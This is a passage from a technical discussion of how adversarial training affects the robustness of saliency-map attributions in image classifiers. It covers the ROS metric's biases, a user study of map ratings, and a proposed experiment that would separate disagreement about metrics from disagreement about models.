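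A larger fall in the denominator would reverse the conclusion. If the logits of the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network moved half as much as those of the ordinary one, ROS would rise by only 9% if the map's relative change were 45% smaller (treating the averages as if they came from one image). The maps would then be much more stable, which would agree with the Gaussian noise test, but ROS would still be worse. Bhusal and colleagues reported only the ratio, so readers cannot tell from their figures which of these happened.

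The numerator is also biased toward changes in low-scoring pixels, because it divides each pixel's change by that pixel's original score. A change from 0.001 to 0.002 contributes 1, while an equal change from 0.500 to 0.501 contributes 0.002. Sparse maps have many scores near zero, and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 made saliency maps sparser, raising their Gini index from 0.49 to 0.68. This could increase the numerator even if the visible part of the map did not change.

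Bhusal and colleagues describe the rise in ROS as a failure in which explanations fluctuate while the logits hardly change. That may be happening, but a high ratio doesn't establish it. A person comparing two heat maps sees roughly the numerator, which is the change in the explanation, but not the logits.

They also asked 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision to rate saliency maps for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 images on a scale from 1 to 5. The students did not know which network had produced each map.

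| Question | Ordinary | Adversarial | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough information to understand the decision | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust in the classification | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Chosen as easiest to understand | 15% | 27% | 58% |

Participants clearly preferred the adversarially trained networks' maps to the ordinary networks' maps, although their ROS ranking is the reverse. Smoothing improved the first rating and the results in the side-by-side choice, but raised trust by only 0.06. Participants never saw how a map changed when the image changed, so the study did not test stability. Other work linking interpretability to robustness also often concerns appearance. According to *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (2019), no earlier work had shown that forcing a network's gradients to be interpretable makes multi-class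 predictions more robust.

### Disagreements about metrics and about models

Halving all the logits of a trained network is an easy way to separate the two kinds of disagreement. Every label and the direction of every saliency map stay the same, but the targeted loss, as Chen and colleagues define it, falls to a quarter and ROS doubles, so the attributions would appear less robust by both measures. Boopathy and colleagues' bound does not change, because D and the gap between the classes both halve.

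The dispute over whether adversarial training helps or harms attributions is therefore largely about metrics. The same network's attribution maps can, at the same time, change less under noise, lie further from a target map and change more per unit of logit change.

A model with robust predictions does not necessarily have robust attributions, or the reverse, and the evidence for this does not depend on the scale of the attribution scores. Boopathy and colleagues' one-class penalty produced fairly stable attribution rankings but almost no accuracy under attack, as AAT had done for Ivankay and colleagues. Ivankay and colleagues also found that adversarially trained networks with different initial weights can match in accuracy under attack but differ in attribution robustness. The two properties may still be positively correlated across common training methods, but neither can be treated as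 a substitute for the other.

It is unclear whether SEP separates the two kinds of robustness. It does if the penalized network's maps turn less under attack than the rewarded network's, although the effect is then the opposite of what the final loss suggests. If the maps turn equally far, SEP has changed only their scale or sparsity.

An experiment to settle this would vary the two training pressures independently. Researchers could train networks with every combination of several weights on a TRADES term and several weights on a penalty for changes in the attribution map's direction, such as the correlation penalty in FAR. They would repeat each combination with several random initializations. They would then run the same strong, untargeted attribution attack on every network and save the perturbed images. For each image, they would record the angle between the original and perturbed maps,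 the lengths of both maps, the change in the logits and the usual distance between maps of different images.

Those records are enough to compute all the disputed metrics. If the metrics rank the same networks differently on the same perturbed images, the disagreement comes from the metrics, and comparing the separate quantities will show which one is responsible. If networks with equal accuracy under attack differ in the angle by more than the variation between initializations, the disagreement reflects a difference between the models.
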